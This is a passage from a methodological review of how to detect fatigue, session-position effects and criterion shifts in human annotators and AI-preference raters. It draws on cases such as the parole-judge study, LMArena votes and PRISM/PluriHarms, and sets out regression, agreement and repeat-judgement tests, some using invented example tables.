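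| | Hate speech | Offensive language |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Published slope per tweet | −0.00057 | −0.00090 |
| t from the published standard error | −3.8 | −5.6 |
| t if the correlation is 0.4 | −1.5 | −2.2 |
| Correlation above which the slope is no longer significant | 0.20 | 0.52 |

After this correction, the hate-speech result is no longer statistically significant, and the offensive-language result narrowly remains so. The true correlation is probably not far from 0.4. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) collected the labels and, in *Annotation Sensitivity*, compared the majority verdicts of different groups of three annotators. Agreement between groups averaged 0.53 for hate speech and 0.69 for offensive language, which implies correlations of roughly 0.28 and 0.43 between single labels. With those correlations, the t values would be about −1.7 and −2.1.

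Beck and colleagues also controlled for annotator and batch, and the slopes hardly changed. These controls do not account for which tweets happened to fall early or late in a batch, an order its annotators shared. An auditor could test for this by shuffling the positions of the 50 tweets within each batch, keeping each tweet's 15 labels together. The dataset is public and records the order, so anyone can run this test.

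Another comparison in the experiment avoids the problem. Kern and colleagues randomly assigned annotators to different versions of the task. In one version, annotators judged all their tweets for hate speech and then judged the same tweets for offensive language. Another version reversed the order. Each question therefore came early for some annotators and late for others, on the same tweets. The share of "offensive" labels was 59.0% on the early pass and 54.4% on the late one, and the share of "hateful" labels was 33.5% and 31.8%, respectively.

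Answering one question may affect the answer to the other, even without fatigue. Two further versions help to check this because they asked both questions about each tweet before moving to the next. In these versions, "hateful" was 1.4 points less common when it was the later question. This is nearly as large as the 1.7-point drop between passes, so question order may explain most of the decline in hate-speech labels. "Offensive" was 0.3 points more common when it was the later question, so question order does not explain its 4.6-point drop. Both methods therefore give stronger evidence of drift in the offensive-language labels than in the hate-speech labels.

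### Falling agreement over ten weeks

Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) followed a labelling project over a longer period in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*. Three students labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, in a training round and seven batches. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. The largest drop, from 0.82 to 0.64, came between the fourth and fifth batches.

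Rushing does not seem to explain the drop in agreement. The students sped up from about 20 seconds per tweet in training to under 9 by the sixth batch, but they sped up most while agreement was still high. They also spent nearly the same time on tweets where they agreed as on tweets where they disagreed. Agreement did not depend much on tweet length either.

The average run of identical labels grew from 1.4 or 1.5 labels in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches. The trend was clear for two of the three students, and the researchers interpret it as labelling on autopilot. But run length also depends on the mix of labels. In the final dataset, 15% of tweets are positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral, and someone who judged each tweet separately would average runs of 1.6. If a batch had only 6% positive tweets and an even split of the rest, that average would rise to 1.8. Comparing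 each batch with shuffled versions of itself, as in the runs test, would control for the mix of labels.

The best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three students labelled a tweet. Agreement was 0.98 on the 901 tweets that all three labelled within the same minute and 0.65 on the 2,148 where the first and last labels were more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people working at the same time share a context and similar energy levels, and recommend that all annotators finish each batch within about 48 hours.

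That may be good advice, but the evidence for it confounds the gap between labels with how late they were made. The average gap was under a day in the first two batches and over 20 days in the seventh. The later batches also overlapped with tests and deadlines at the students' university. Comparing short and long gaps within one batch would help to separate the effect of the gap from that of lateness. Three students who labeled the same tweet in the same minute may also have been sitting together. The platform hid their labels from one another, but they could have talked, and agreement of 0.98 is surprisingly high on a task where they otherwise often confused negative and neutral.

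The paper also recommends having annotators relabel a small fixed set of tweets at the start of each batch. If agreement falls on this set too, harder tweets cannot explain the decline.

### When the content changes with the clock

In LMArena's votes, which are real preferences between AI responses, time in a session can be confounded with content. Sessions run to as many as 118 votes, but about 70% of votes are the first in their session, so the average session has only 1.4 votes. Evidence about later votes therefore comes from the minority of users who chose to continue.

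Those users are also judging something different, because the last winning answer becomes context for the next pair of models. After a tie, each new model receives the previous answer from its own side, so the two models continue different conversations.

Google's Gemini models won less often on later votes than on first votes, while Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet won more often. LMArena looked separately at later votes where the last winning answer had also come from a Gemini model. In those cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro's decline from the first vote to the second was much smaller, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's was smaller still. This suggests that Gemini models do worse when they continue another model's conversation. An auditor with only the vote order might instead conclude that users tire of Gemini's style.

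The comparison is inconclusive because it also selects users who had just preferred a Gemini answer and may like Gemini's answers in general. The same analysis of OpenAI's models gave mixed results.

Changes to LMArena can also look like rater drift. The site launched a new interface in May 2025 and also replaced the AI model that sorts prompts into categories. The share of "instruction following" prompts fell, largely because the new classifier is stricter. An auditor who tracked preferences within that category could find a change point even if users and responses had stayed the same.

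LMArena reports that the weights its ranking model gives to style, such as length and formatting, were fairly stable over time. This is one of the few published checks of whether people's tastes in AI responses drift. The weights are averaged over a changing group of visitors, so the check could miss opposite changes in different users.

### When the end of a session depends on the answers

The most famous case of drift within a session comes from parole hearings. Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (*Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, 2011) studied 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges, whose two meal breaks split each day into three sessions. The share of favourable rulings fell from about 65% at the start of a session to nearly zero at the end, then returned to about 65% after the meal. The researchers suggested that repeated decisions tire judges, who then choose the easier option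 of refusing parole.

Danziger and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of the number of cases decided from that of the minutes elapsed. When they put both into one model, only the number of cases was significant, which hints that making decisions is more tiring than the passage of time alone. But the two measures had a correlation of 0.72, which in a simple model with two predictors makes each standard error about 44% larger than if they were uncorrelated, and Danziger and colleagues advise caution.

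Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied in the same year that the order of cases was not random. They had interviewed lawyers, a parole judge and prison and court staff, and learned that the board tries to finish all the cases from one prison before a break. Within each session, prisoners without a lawyer usually go last. In their data, prisoners without a lawyer succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 35% for those with one. This ordering alone could lower the success rate by at most 20 percentage points, even if every early prisoner had a lawyer and no late one did. Danziger and colleagues answered that the trend remained after they controlled for lawyers, but Glöckner (2016) points out in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* that they did not report whether it was as large.

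Glöckner showed that the share of favourable rulings can decline during a session even when cases come in random order and the judge never tires. Favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average and unfavourable ones 5.2. He simulated a judge who rules without error, works for about an hour, and postpones any case that would run over the limit. With five minutes left, 46% of the unfavourable cases would still fit, compared with 12% of the favourable ones. Since 36% of all cases deserved a favourable ruling, 13% of the cases that fit at that point would receive a favourable ruling. The postponed cases open the next session and raise the share of favourable rulings at its start.

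The simulated rate fell from about 45% to near zero. Danziger and colleagues had left the last 5% of cases in each session out of their graph because few sessions lasted that long. The last case before a break is more likely to be long, and therefore favourable. When Glöckner simulated a judge who did not know how long the next case would take, but whose rulings were slightly correlated with the ones before, this omission created a drop of about 15 points.

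Glöckner estimates that these mechanisms explain 15 to 45 points of the original decline. They do not explain why the first rulings of the day were so favourable, and he does not rule out a real effect of fatigue.

Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025) analysed 804 newly collected rulings from the same setting in *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*. Two of the four researchers had worked on the original study. Favourable rulings fell from about 60% to about 30% within sessions, roughly half the original decline. The researchers suggest that the decline may be smaller partly because they included the last cases of each session. It did not seem to depend on lawyers, and they found little sign that judges were aiming for a fixed session length. A moderate effect of position therefore looks plausible, but not the near-total collapse reported in 2011.

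Preference raters can create the same artefact. A rater who opens a pair of long responses five minutes before lunch may skip it or leave it for later. The last pairs of each session will tend to have shorter responses that differ less in length, so the preference for longer responses will seem to fade as the session goes on. To see how large this effect could be, an auditor can simulate raters whose tastes never change, give them the real pairs in the real order, and let them stop before long pairs. A platform can prevent most of the effect by ending each session after a set number of pairs and logging skipped pairs.

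## Tests for whether a rater's condition changes what is preferred

Time on shift is an indirect measure of a rater's condition, since two people three hours into a shift may feel different. An auditor with a measure of the condition itself can test whether raters reward different properties of a response when they are tired, rushed or upset.

### Measuring a rater's condition

| Measure | How to get it | What it misses |
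| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-reported mood or fatigue | Ask one question every half hour or so | People use the scale differently, and may hide tiredness from an employer |
| Response time | Log when each pair appears and when the rater chooses | Hard pairs also take longer |
| Hours worked | Add up time from the log | Poor sleep, a second job, unlogged work |
| Recent share of distressing prompts | Classify the rater's last 20 or 50 prompts | Exposure on other projects, and how the rater reacted |

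Response times are easy to collect. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), the interface recorded the activity of 21 evaluators as they judged AI responses, which added no time to the task. A judgement took 56 or 57 seconds on average, excluding idle pauses longer than 30 seconds. This exclusion keeps breaks out of the average, but it would also remove a long pause that a rater took because a prompt was upsetting.

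A fast answer may come from a careless rater, a practised one or an easy pair. To use response times as a sign of fatigue, an auditor should therefore compare each time with the rater's usual speed and with other raters' times on the same pair. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026), which uses response times to improve estimates of what a population prefers rather than to detect fatigue, notes that standard preference datasets do not yet log them. MultiPref is an exception.

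Test questions with known answers measure attention more directly. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) chose pairs on which an existing reward model was very confident and mixed them into a preference task for 90 online annotators. Annotators who answered all the test questions correctly were also more accurate on the other pairs. Such questions can detect random clicking, but they would probably miss a criterion shift, because a rater who has started to overvalue warmth will still choose a response that is better in nearly every way.

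### How measurement error shrinks an effect

The reliability of a measure is the share of its variance that reflects real differences. If the errors are random, a simple regression slope shrinks in proportion:

expected slope = true slope × reliability

Suppose the weight that raters give to emotional validation truly rises by 0.2 for each point of fatigue. If the fatigue measure has a reliability of 0.5, the auditor should expect to find a rise of only 0.1. The auditor also needs twice as large a sample to detect the effect. Dividing the estimate by the reliability corrects its size on average but also doubles the margin of error, so the evidence is no stronger. In a logistic model, the formula is an approximation that works well for small effects.

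Comparing raters with themselves removes lasting differences between people, but it can make this problem worse. Suppose fatigue scores have a variance of 4, of which 2 comes from lasting differences between people, 1 from real changes within each person and 1 from error. The raw scores have a reliability of 3/4, which falls to 1/2 once the auditor subtracts each person's average.

Errors in measuring the responses can also shrink the estimated effect. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk require their automated measures of emotional style to reach a reliability above 0.7. If a fatigue score has a reliability of 0.5 and a validation score has 0.7, and the two are unrelated, an estimate of how fatigue changes the weight on validation shrinks to about 0.5 × 0.7 = 35% of its true size.

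Non-random error in raters' reports of how they feel can create an apparent effect. A rater asked just after choosing a comforting answer to a sad prompt may report feeling worse because of the timing. Asking before a block of pairs is safer than asking after it.

### The interaction test

The central test asks whether the weight on a feature changes with the rater's state:

log-odds(left) = b + w · d + state × (e + g · d)

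Here d is the list of feature differences, left minus right, and w is the list of weights when the state score is zero. The list g gives the change in each weight per point of the state score, and e is the change in side bias per point. State appears in no other term because the rater is in the same state while reading both responses.

The features might be length, hedging and emotional validation. To measure validation, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose counting validating phrases, such as "you had every right to be angry", per 100 tokens (words or parts of words). They would leave out any phrase close to a word such as "if" or "but", as in "your anger makes sense, but". An auditor can apply this measure to both responses in a pair.

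People who are often tired may also have different tastes. The auditor should therefore split the state score into each rater's average and the deviation from that average, and let both interact with the features. Only the second interaction measures how a rater's preferences change with their state.

The table shows an invented result for raters who each worked both rested and tired sessions, with pairs assigned at random. Each feature is measured in standard deviations of the difference between responses. Every coefficient has a standard error of 0.04.

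| Feature | Rested | Tired | Change | Tired ÷ rested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 1.00 | 0.60 | −0.40 | 0.60 |
| Length | 0.50 | 0.31 | −0.19 | 0.62 |
| Hedging | −0.40 | −0.23 | +0.17 | 0.58 |
| Emotional validation | 0.30 | 0.45 | +0.15 | 1.50 |

All four changes are statistically significant on their own, but only the rise in the validation coefficient needs an explanation other than added noise. The coefficients for accuracy, length and hedging all shrank by about 40% when raters were tired, which is what added noise would do. An auditor who interpreted each change separately might mistake this shrinkage for tired raters caring less about accuracy and length and minding hedging less.

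The ordinary test also understates that rise. Relative to accuracy, the weight on validation rose from 0.30 to 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75. If its coefficient had stayed at 0.30, the ordinary test would have found no change, even though the weight on validation would have risen relative to everything else.

### Separating noise from a change in taste

Swait and Louviere (1993), in *The Role of the Scale Parameter*, warned marketing researchers that the size of the coefficients in such models depends on how random the choices are. Allison (1999), in *Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups*, showed how this can mislead. In data on 301 male and 177 female biochemists, each extra article raised the odds of promotion by about 8% for men and 4% for women. Every other coefficient was smaller for women too, so the gap was not necessarily evidence of discrimination. Allison suggested that unmeasured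 career differences may have mattered more for women, making their promotions harder to predict. A model with the same underlying effects for both sexes, but more randomness for women, fitted the data acceptably (p = 0.13).

The same approach works for rested and tired labels. The auditor fits three models, each with a separate side term for each state:

1. All the weights are the same in both states.
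2. A single factor c multiplies all the weights in the tired state.
3. Every weight can differ between the states.

Twice the gain in log-likelihood, a measure of how well a model fits, follows a chi-square distribution if the extra parameters are unnecessary. For the invented table, the results would be approximately these:

| Comparison | Twice the gain | Extra parameters | What a significant result means |
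| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model 1 to model 2 | 47.6 | 1 | The weights are larger or smaller overall |
| Model 2 to model 3 | 29.7 | 3 | The ratios between weights have changed |

Both results are far beyond chance, so noise alone cannot explain the table.

The first comparison can show a difference in randomness when only the coefficients differ. Williams (2009), in *Using Heterogeneous Choice Models To Compare Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups*, simulated two groups whose choices were equally random but whose true coefficients differed. The test wrongly found a difference in randomness in the vast majority of runs, because model 2 has no other way to account for the changed coefficients. In the invented table, model 2 estimates c at 0.68 because the rise in validation's weight raises the estimate. If validation alone has a separate weight, c falls to 0.60 and the model fits almost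 perfectly.

The order of the tests matters for the same reason. When Allison added the difference in randomness first, the difference in the value of an article was no longer significant. Williams points out that if they are added in the opposite order, the article difference is significant and the difference in randomness is not. An auditor should therefore look at the second comparison before interpreting c.

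Even then, the data can't identify which weight changed. Tired raters who became *more* consistent but cared much less about accuracy, length and hedging would produce the same coefficients. To tell which weight changed, the auditor has to assume that the weight on at least one feature stayed the same. The auditor can estimate the change in the ratio of the validation weight to the accuracy weight without that assumption.

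Unmeasured features are a more serious problem. Suppose tired raters begin to reward humour, which the auditor has not measured and is unrelated to the measured features. If humour adds as much variation to their choices as chance already did, Allison's formula implies that every measured coefficient will shrink by about 29%. The auditor will see what looks like pure noise, although the raters' criteria have changed. A finding of "only noise" is therefore reliable only to the extent that the auditor has measured the features raters use.

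These chi-square tests assume that labels are independent, so the auditor also needs to allow for clustering by rater. For the second comparison, the auditor can repeatedly draw whole raters at random, with replacement, and recalculate the ratios each time to see how much they vary. Shuffling the rested and tired marks would not work here, because it would remove any difference in noise along with any difference in taste.

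If fatigue is a score rather than two categories, c can be replaced with e^(−k × fatigue), where a positive k means that choices get more random as fatigue rises. Williams recommends this wider family of models because it can include several causes of randomness at once. But Williams also cites simulations by Luke Keele and David Park in which leaving out a relevant cause of randomness gave worse estimates than ignoring unequal randomness altogether.

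Kuha and Mills (2017), in *On Group Comparisons with Logistic Regression Models*, argue that this problem is overstated because it exists only when the quantity of interest is a hidden continuous one behind the yes-or-no outcome. If the outcome itself is of interest, the ordinary coefficients correctly describe how it differs between groups. They give choices between products as a case where the hidden quantity, the difference in value to the chooser, can be of interest. For preference labels, the ordinary coefficients are enough to describe how the labels changed, but a claim that the raters' tastes changed requires the ratios.

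### What choice experiments have found

Researchers in transport and health have run these tests on people choosing between described options, a task similar in form to preference labelling but with much less to read. In *Not bored yet*, Hess, Hensher and Daly (2012) analysed surveys from four countries in which people made 8 to 16 choices between journeys that differed in features such as time and cost. Each person saw the choices in a different random order. An influential 1994 study had found that choices became noisier as a survey went on, but Hess and colleagues found no clear trend of this kind in any of their datasets. In most of the datasets, the weights people gave to the features did change from one choice to the next, but not all by the same factor. In one sample, people grew more sensitive to tolls and travel time, perhaps because they were learning what they wanted.

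Results from a Danish sample of 1,725 people show why the side term needs separate treatment. The common factor dropped sharply after the first choice, as if people had become more careless. Hess and colleagues traced the drop to a strong bias toward the left option in the first task, and that bias then faded quickly. Their common factor multiplied the side term as well as the weights, so it fell when the side bias did.

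Other results differ. *Testing a discrete choice experiment including duration to value health states* found that choices between health states became noisier towards the end. A test that allowed for this still narrowly rejected the hypothesis that the weights stayed the same throughout. *Learning and fatigue effects revisited* (Czajkowski, Giergiczny and Greene, 2014) describes the wider evidence as mixed and warns that learning and fatigue can change both people's tastes and the randomness of their choices.

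These surveys are short. In *Balancing the rota*, Dall'Ora, Barker and colleagues (2026) asked 1,449 nurses to make 12 choices between shift patterns, and tested whether the weights on the most influential features changed with task number. The median nurse finished the survey in about seven minutes, so results from such surveys are weak evidence about raters' preferences in the fourth hour of a shift.

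Direct measurements with AI responses are rarer. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* warns of a risk that annotators under time pressure may rely on superficial features, which would be a criterion shift, and recommends checking unusually fast judgements. *Cognitive Exoskeleton* (2025) cites a similar finding about risky choices, in which people under high time pressure spent more time looking at the negative aspects of an option, while people under low pressure preferred the positive ones. Mortágua (2025), in *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning*, reports that simulated annotators made fewer labelling errors when software took their mood and fatigue into account in assigning tasks. The simulation assumed that fatigue reduces performance by 2% or 4%, so the result provides no evidence about real people.

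### The exposure prediction

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that the longer raters have spent with distressing content, the more they will prefer responses that validate the user unconditionally. If AI models are warm only because developers trained them to be, raters' preferences should not change with exposure.

An auditor can test this by letting the weight on validation vary with each rater's total hours of exposure. If the prediction is right, the weight never falls as exposure increases. A straight-line fit could miss a fall that follows a rise, so the auditor should also estimate the weight separately for, say, five levels of exposure. The prediction allows the weight to level off after rising, but not to clearly fall.

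A rater's total exposure to distressing content can only grow, so it increases along with experience and the calendar date. Separating their effects requires raters who saw such content at different rates. If the most affected raters quit, the estimated effect of exposure will be too small, because those who remain at high exposure will be the least affected.

The two possible sources of strain would leave different traces. If strain carries over from earlier safety labelling, the preference for validation should depend on a rater's previous assignments, and it may already be high in the first few pairs of a session. If it comes from the preference task itself, the preference should grow within a session as the recent share of distressing prompts rises. One model can include both:

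change in weight on validation = g₁ × (hours of safety labelling in the past week) + g₂ × (distressing share of the last 20 preference prompts)

The auditor must also let the weight depend on the topic of the *current* prompt, because a comforting answer may simply be better when the user is grieving. If distressing prompts arrive in batches, a rater who has just seen several is probably looking at another one.

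### How task routing can imitate both pathways

Task routing determines which projects and prompts each rater gets. A vendor might reasonably send prompts about self-harm to people with experience of safety labelling. Suppose every rater, whatever their condition, chooses the more validating response 65% of the time on crisis prompts and 50% of the time on others. If former safety labellers get 60% crisis prompts and everyone else gets 20%, the two groups will choose the validating response 59% and 53% of the time. This gap looks like carry-over from safety labelling, but it comes entirely from the mix of prompts each group received.

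Routing can also produce a pattern that looks like an effect of exposure within preference work. If a platform gives raters the most serious prompts only after they have handled milder ones, raters with recent exposure will tend to get more serious prompts, for which more validation may be appropriate. Controlling for broad topics will not remove this difference, because mild and serious prompts may both be labeled "crisis".

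Vendors may also choose unusually empathetic people for difficult work, which would be a difference in traits, or train safety labellers to value supportive language, which would be a difference in instructions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that the detailed routing logs needed to check such explanations are often missing.

A partial remedy is to give all raters occasional blocks of pairs drawn at random from a common pool, whatever their other work. Routing then cannot affect which pairs the auditor compares. If raters also complete a block before their first safety assignment, the auditor can measure how each person's choices changed. Safety labellers' choices may still have changed for other reasons, such as training.

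### Experiments on breaks, workload and prompts

Observational and experimental data can lead to opposite conclusions. In *Affect and creative performance on crowdsourcing platforms*, online workers primed to feel happy did better on creative tasks, while workers who reported feeling happy did worse. An auditor who had only the self-reports might have concluded that happiness harms creative work.

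A developer can avoid this problem by randomising working conditions. Each rater might have a break every hour on some days and only one long break on others, in random order. At the end of each session, everyone judges a block of pairs drawn at random from the same pool. The auditor then compares the weights in those final blocks between the two break schedules. The same design works for session length or for the share of distressing prompts earlier in the session.

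The platform records each rater's schedule exactly, so errors in measuring fatigue do not shrink the estimated effect of the schedule. But the schedule could affect preferences for reasons other than fatigue. Raters may discuss the guidelines during a break, and a longer session gives them more practice. Asking raters about fatigue before the final block at least shows whether the schedule changed how tired they were.

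A large developer can afford such experiments. An auditor who wants an 80% chance of detecting a change of 0.1 in the weight on validation needs about 7,850 independent labels in each condition. A change of that size would move an even choice to 52.5% when the responses differ in validation by one standard deviation. At the average speed in *PERSONAJUDGE*, the final blocks would take about 250 hours of work in total, and more if raters differ in how they respond.

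The hypothesis about strain is harder to test in this way. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest comparing raters under neutral and deliberately stressful conditions, and people with and without clinical training in regulating emotions. They say such studies need ethical review because they could retraumatise participants. Consent is also a problem when people with low pay and insecure contracts may feel unable to refuse. At a minimum, participants should know what they will see and be able to stop without losing pay.

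A more defensible experiment reduces strain instead of adding it. A vendor that plans to introduce more breaks, or a limit on distressing prompts, could randomly choose which teams get the change first. Nobody's conditions would get worse, and the teams still waiting would be the control group. If preferences did not change, the auditor still could not rule out an effect of strain, because the damage from years of exposure may outlast a few weeks of relief.

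## Comparing the same or similar pairs without quality labels

If pairs were not randomly assigned, tired raters may have judged harder pairs than rested raters did. An auditor can rule this out by comparing labels on the same pair, because the two responses are then the same in each judgement, whatever their quality. If a dataset has no repeated or overlapping judgements, the auditor has only weaker options, such as comparing similar pairs or estimating quality with another AI model.

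### The same rater judges a pair twice

As noted earlier, the ten people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* who repeated their comparisons preferred the same response 68% of the time (51 of 75 cases), which is what chance would produce if they picked a stable favourite 80% of the time. In general, if they pick their favourite with probability q each time, regardless of the earlier choice,

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

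If the 75 comparisons are independent, the 95% interval for agreement is about 57% to 77%, which puts q between 0.68 and 0.87. If comparisons by the same person had a correlation of 0.1, the range for q would widen to between 0.63 and 0.89.

The real q probably varies between pairs. If people chose at random on half the pairs and picked their favourite 92% of the time on the rest, agreement would also be 68%, but the average q would be only 0.71. The scale also included "about the same", so some of the 24 mismatches may be ties instead of reversals. If 12 were ties, people stayed on the same side of the scale in 51 of the remaining 63 comparisons, and q would be 0.89.

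People repeated 74% of their strong preferences and 59% of their slight ones, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.17). The researchers tested their reward model only on the strong preferences, because they seemed more reliable. An audit should also include the slight ones, since a change in a rater's state is most likely to alter a close choice.

To test for a state effect, the auditor has to vary the rater's condition between the two judgements. Each rater could judge one group of pairs twice while rested and a second group once rested and once tired, with the platform assigning pairs to groups at random. If q is 0.8 when rested and 0.7 when tired, agreement will be 68% in the first group and 62% in the second. This drop could come from added noise or from a criterion shift.

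The direction of the changes is more informative. Among pairs judged in both states, the auditor counts how often the rater chose the warmer response only when tired and how often only when rested. If fatigue adds δ to the log-odds of choosing the warmer response on every pair, the expected ratio of these counts is e^δ, whatever the quality of the responses. With counts of 45 and 25, the estimate of δ is 0.59, and McNemar's test, used earlier for swapped sides, gives p = 0.02. Selecting pairs by the rater's first answer would bias this comparison. If every repeated pair is one where the rater first chose the warmer response, every change will be away from warmth.

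Hidden repeats can also miss a change that occurred. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, two annotators labelled single sentences in two batches, and 40 early sentences in each batch reappeared later in that batch. One annotator gave the same label to 61 of the 80 repeats, and the other to 67. The first changed three labels to "annoying" and four from "annoying" to something else. The second changed two to "annoying" and none away from it.

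These repeats provide little evidence about drift in the "annoying" labels. Each annotator used that label for fewer than one sentence in ten, so most repeats only tested whether a sentence labeled acceptable would get the same label again. A significant result at the 5% level requires at least six changed labels, even if all the changes go in one direction. The repeats also could not detect the second annotator's jump between batches, described earlier, because each repeat was in the same batch as the original.

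For routine checks, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat and at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator. That many repeats is enough to study a pool of annotators but not to judge an individual. For example, flagging anyone who gives the same answer on ten or fewer of 20 repeats would flag 59% of annotators who choose at random, but also 7% of those whose true repeat rate is 68%.

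### Several raters judge one pair

If a rested rater and a tired rater judge the same pair, the auditor can use the model

log-odds(longer response) = pair term + δ × tired

The pair term stands for everything about the two responses that affects the choice. The auditor does not need to estimate it. Let the odds that the rested rater chooses the longer response be k, so the tired rater's odds are k × e^δ. The probability that only the tired rater chooses it is proportional to k × e^δ, and the probability that only the rested rater does is proportional to k. The k cancels, so when the two disagree,

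chance that the tired rater chose the longer response = e^δ / (1 + e^δ)

Pairs on which the two raters agree provide no information about δ. With more than two raters per pair, the auditor uses conditional logistic regression, which takes the number of raters who chose the longer response as fixed and models the probability that those particular raters chose it.

Suppose a rested and a tired rater both judge 600 pairs and disagree on 230. The tired rater chose the longer response in 135 of these and the rested rater in the other 95. Then δ is the natural logarithm of 135/95, or 0.35, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 0.61. For a pair where a rested rater would be equally likely to choose either response, fatigue would raise the probability of choosing the longer one from 50% to 59%, with a 95% interval from 52% to 65%. An ordinary logistic regression with a separate term for each pair would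 estimate δ as 0.70, twice the correct value, because two labels per pair are too few to estimate each term.

The method needs many labels because it uses only the pairs on which raters disagree. Detecting a shift from 50% to 53% with 80% power takes about 2,180 disagreements. If raters disagree on 35% of pairs, the audit needs about 6,200 pairs and 12,500 labels, compared with 8,800 independent labels under random assignment. However, the auditor does not have to assume that the two groups saw similar pairs.

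Raters differ even when the pair is fixed, so ideally each rater labels in both states and the model includes a term for each rater as well. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100, then tested the influence of lasting traits using a model with a term for each prompt. People with more experience of online toxicity gave higher harm ratings, but all the traits together explained only 2.3% of the variance. Because people rated single prompts, even part of that small effect could come from some raters being harsher overall, a difference that would cancel in a comparison.

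Conditional logistic regression also assumes that fatigue shifts the log-odds by the same amount on every pair. Added noise instead moves the choice probabilities for each pair towards 50%, so δ will be negative if raters usually favour the longer response. To check, the auditor can use other raters' labels to split the pairs by whether the longer or shorter response is favoured. A growing preference for longer responses makes δ positive in both groups, while noise makes it negative where the longer response is favoured and positive where the shorter one is.

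The term "conditional logistic model" can cause confusion because it doesn't always refer to a comparison of different raters on the same pair. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* uses the term for a Bradley-Terry model with features, which it fits to HelpSteer and other preference data. That model uses the differences between two responses to predict which one wins.

### Agreement between raters by state

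Another common check is whether tired raters agree with each other less than rested raters do. Raw agreement is hard to interpret because some of it happens by chance. Cohen's kappa, Krippendorff's alpha and similar statistics adjust for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people judged which of two arguments was more persuasive and agreed 56.0% of the time. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time, so 56.0% is 12% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. The reported alpha is 0.118.

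Kappa also depends on how often raters use each label. The two annotators agreed on whether the label "annoying" applied for 88% of 989 sentences. But because both rarely used the label, they would have agreed on 85% by chance, so kappa is only 0.18. Gwet's AC1, which calculates chance agreement differently, is 0.86 for the same labels. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) notes the same problem for AI judges when one model wins most comparisons. If tired raters happened to see more one-sided pairs, their kappa could fall even if they judged just as carefully.

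Ties can have a similar effect. Human annotators in *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), who compared research ideas, gave the same verdict in 44.0% of cases and opposite verdicts in 10%. In the rest, one declared a tie and the other preferred one idea. If tired raters use ties differently, exact agreement may change even when raters contradict each other just as often, so an auditor should report both figures.

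Agreement can even rise when raters' criteria change together. The table shows the average agreement between two raters over the two invented pairs from the start. Response A is more accurate but less warm than B, and C is both more accurate and warmer than D.

| Effect of tiredness | Both rested | One rested, one tired | Both tired |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Added noise (c halves) | 70% | 62% | 57% |
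| Strong criterion shift (warmth weight rises from 0.5 to 2) | 70% | 65% | 74% |

With the criterion shift, tired raters agree more than rested ones, although most of them now prefer B to A. If every rater in a dataset were under the same strain, an auditor would see only the 74% and might take it as a sign of good data. Agreement measures whether raters make the same choices, so it cannot reveal a shift they all share.

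If the dataset contains both states, the mixed column can help distinguish noise from a criterion shift. For each column, the auditor subtracts 50% from the agreement and doubles the result. If tired raters have the same preferences as rested ones but follow them less reliably, the mixed result will be close to the square root of the product of the other two results. For the noise row, this relationship predicts a mixed agreement of 62%, which matches the table. For the criterion shift, it predicts 72%, well above the 65% in the table. The comparison requires random placement of the responses on screen and several labels per pair in each state.

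### Similar items in PRISM and PluriHarms

If raters never see the same item twice, an auditor can compare each rater's scores for nearly identical items. Ghafouri and colleagues used text-similarity software to find similar items, then checked whether the same person had scored them at least 15 points apart. Both datasets contain ratings from 0 to 100, not choices between responses.

| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
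| --- | --- | --- |
| What people rated | AI responses | Harm of prompts |
| Minimum similarity | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Pairs of ratings | 683 | 673 |
| Differing by 15 points or more | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Rate for the median annotator | 56.4% | 36.7% |

The PRISM rate depends heavily on which items the researchers compare. A robustness check in the same paper uses a much larger pool of 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold, and 55% of them are inconsistent.

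Similar items may also deserve different scores. Of the 136 inconsistent PRISM cases, only 65 had identical responses, and 44 of those also came from the same model. Ghafouri and colleagues read these 44 and judged that 25 (57%) reflected no real preference. One person, for instance, scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers had selected all 44 because the scores were far apart, so the 57% is not an estimate for PRISM as a whole.

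The PluriHarms comparisons come from just seven pairs of prompts, three of which the researchers considered equivalent. Two requests for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems had average harm ratings of 79.6 and 64.7, so the group as a whole reacted differently to the wording. Two questions about finding weaknesses in software averaged 48.2 and 49.3, even though 22% of annotators rated them more than 30 points apart, because individual differences in opposite directions cancelled out. Each person rated each prompt once, so these differences combine the effect of wording with any change in the rater between the two ratings. An auditor studying rater state would need to know when the person gave each rating and what state they were in at the time.

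The 13.2-point gap mentioned earlier comes from a different measure, the inconsistency ratio. Ghafouri and colleagues calculated it by comparing how much each PluriHarms annotator's ratings varied within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much random sets of that person's ratings varied. The half of annotators with lower ratios gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the other half.

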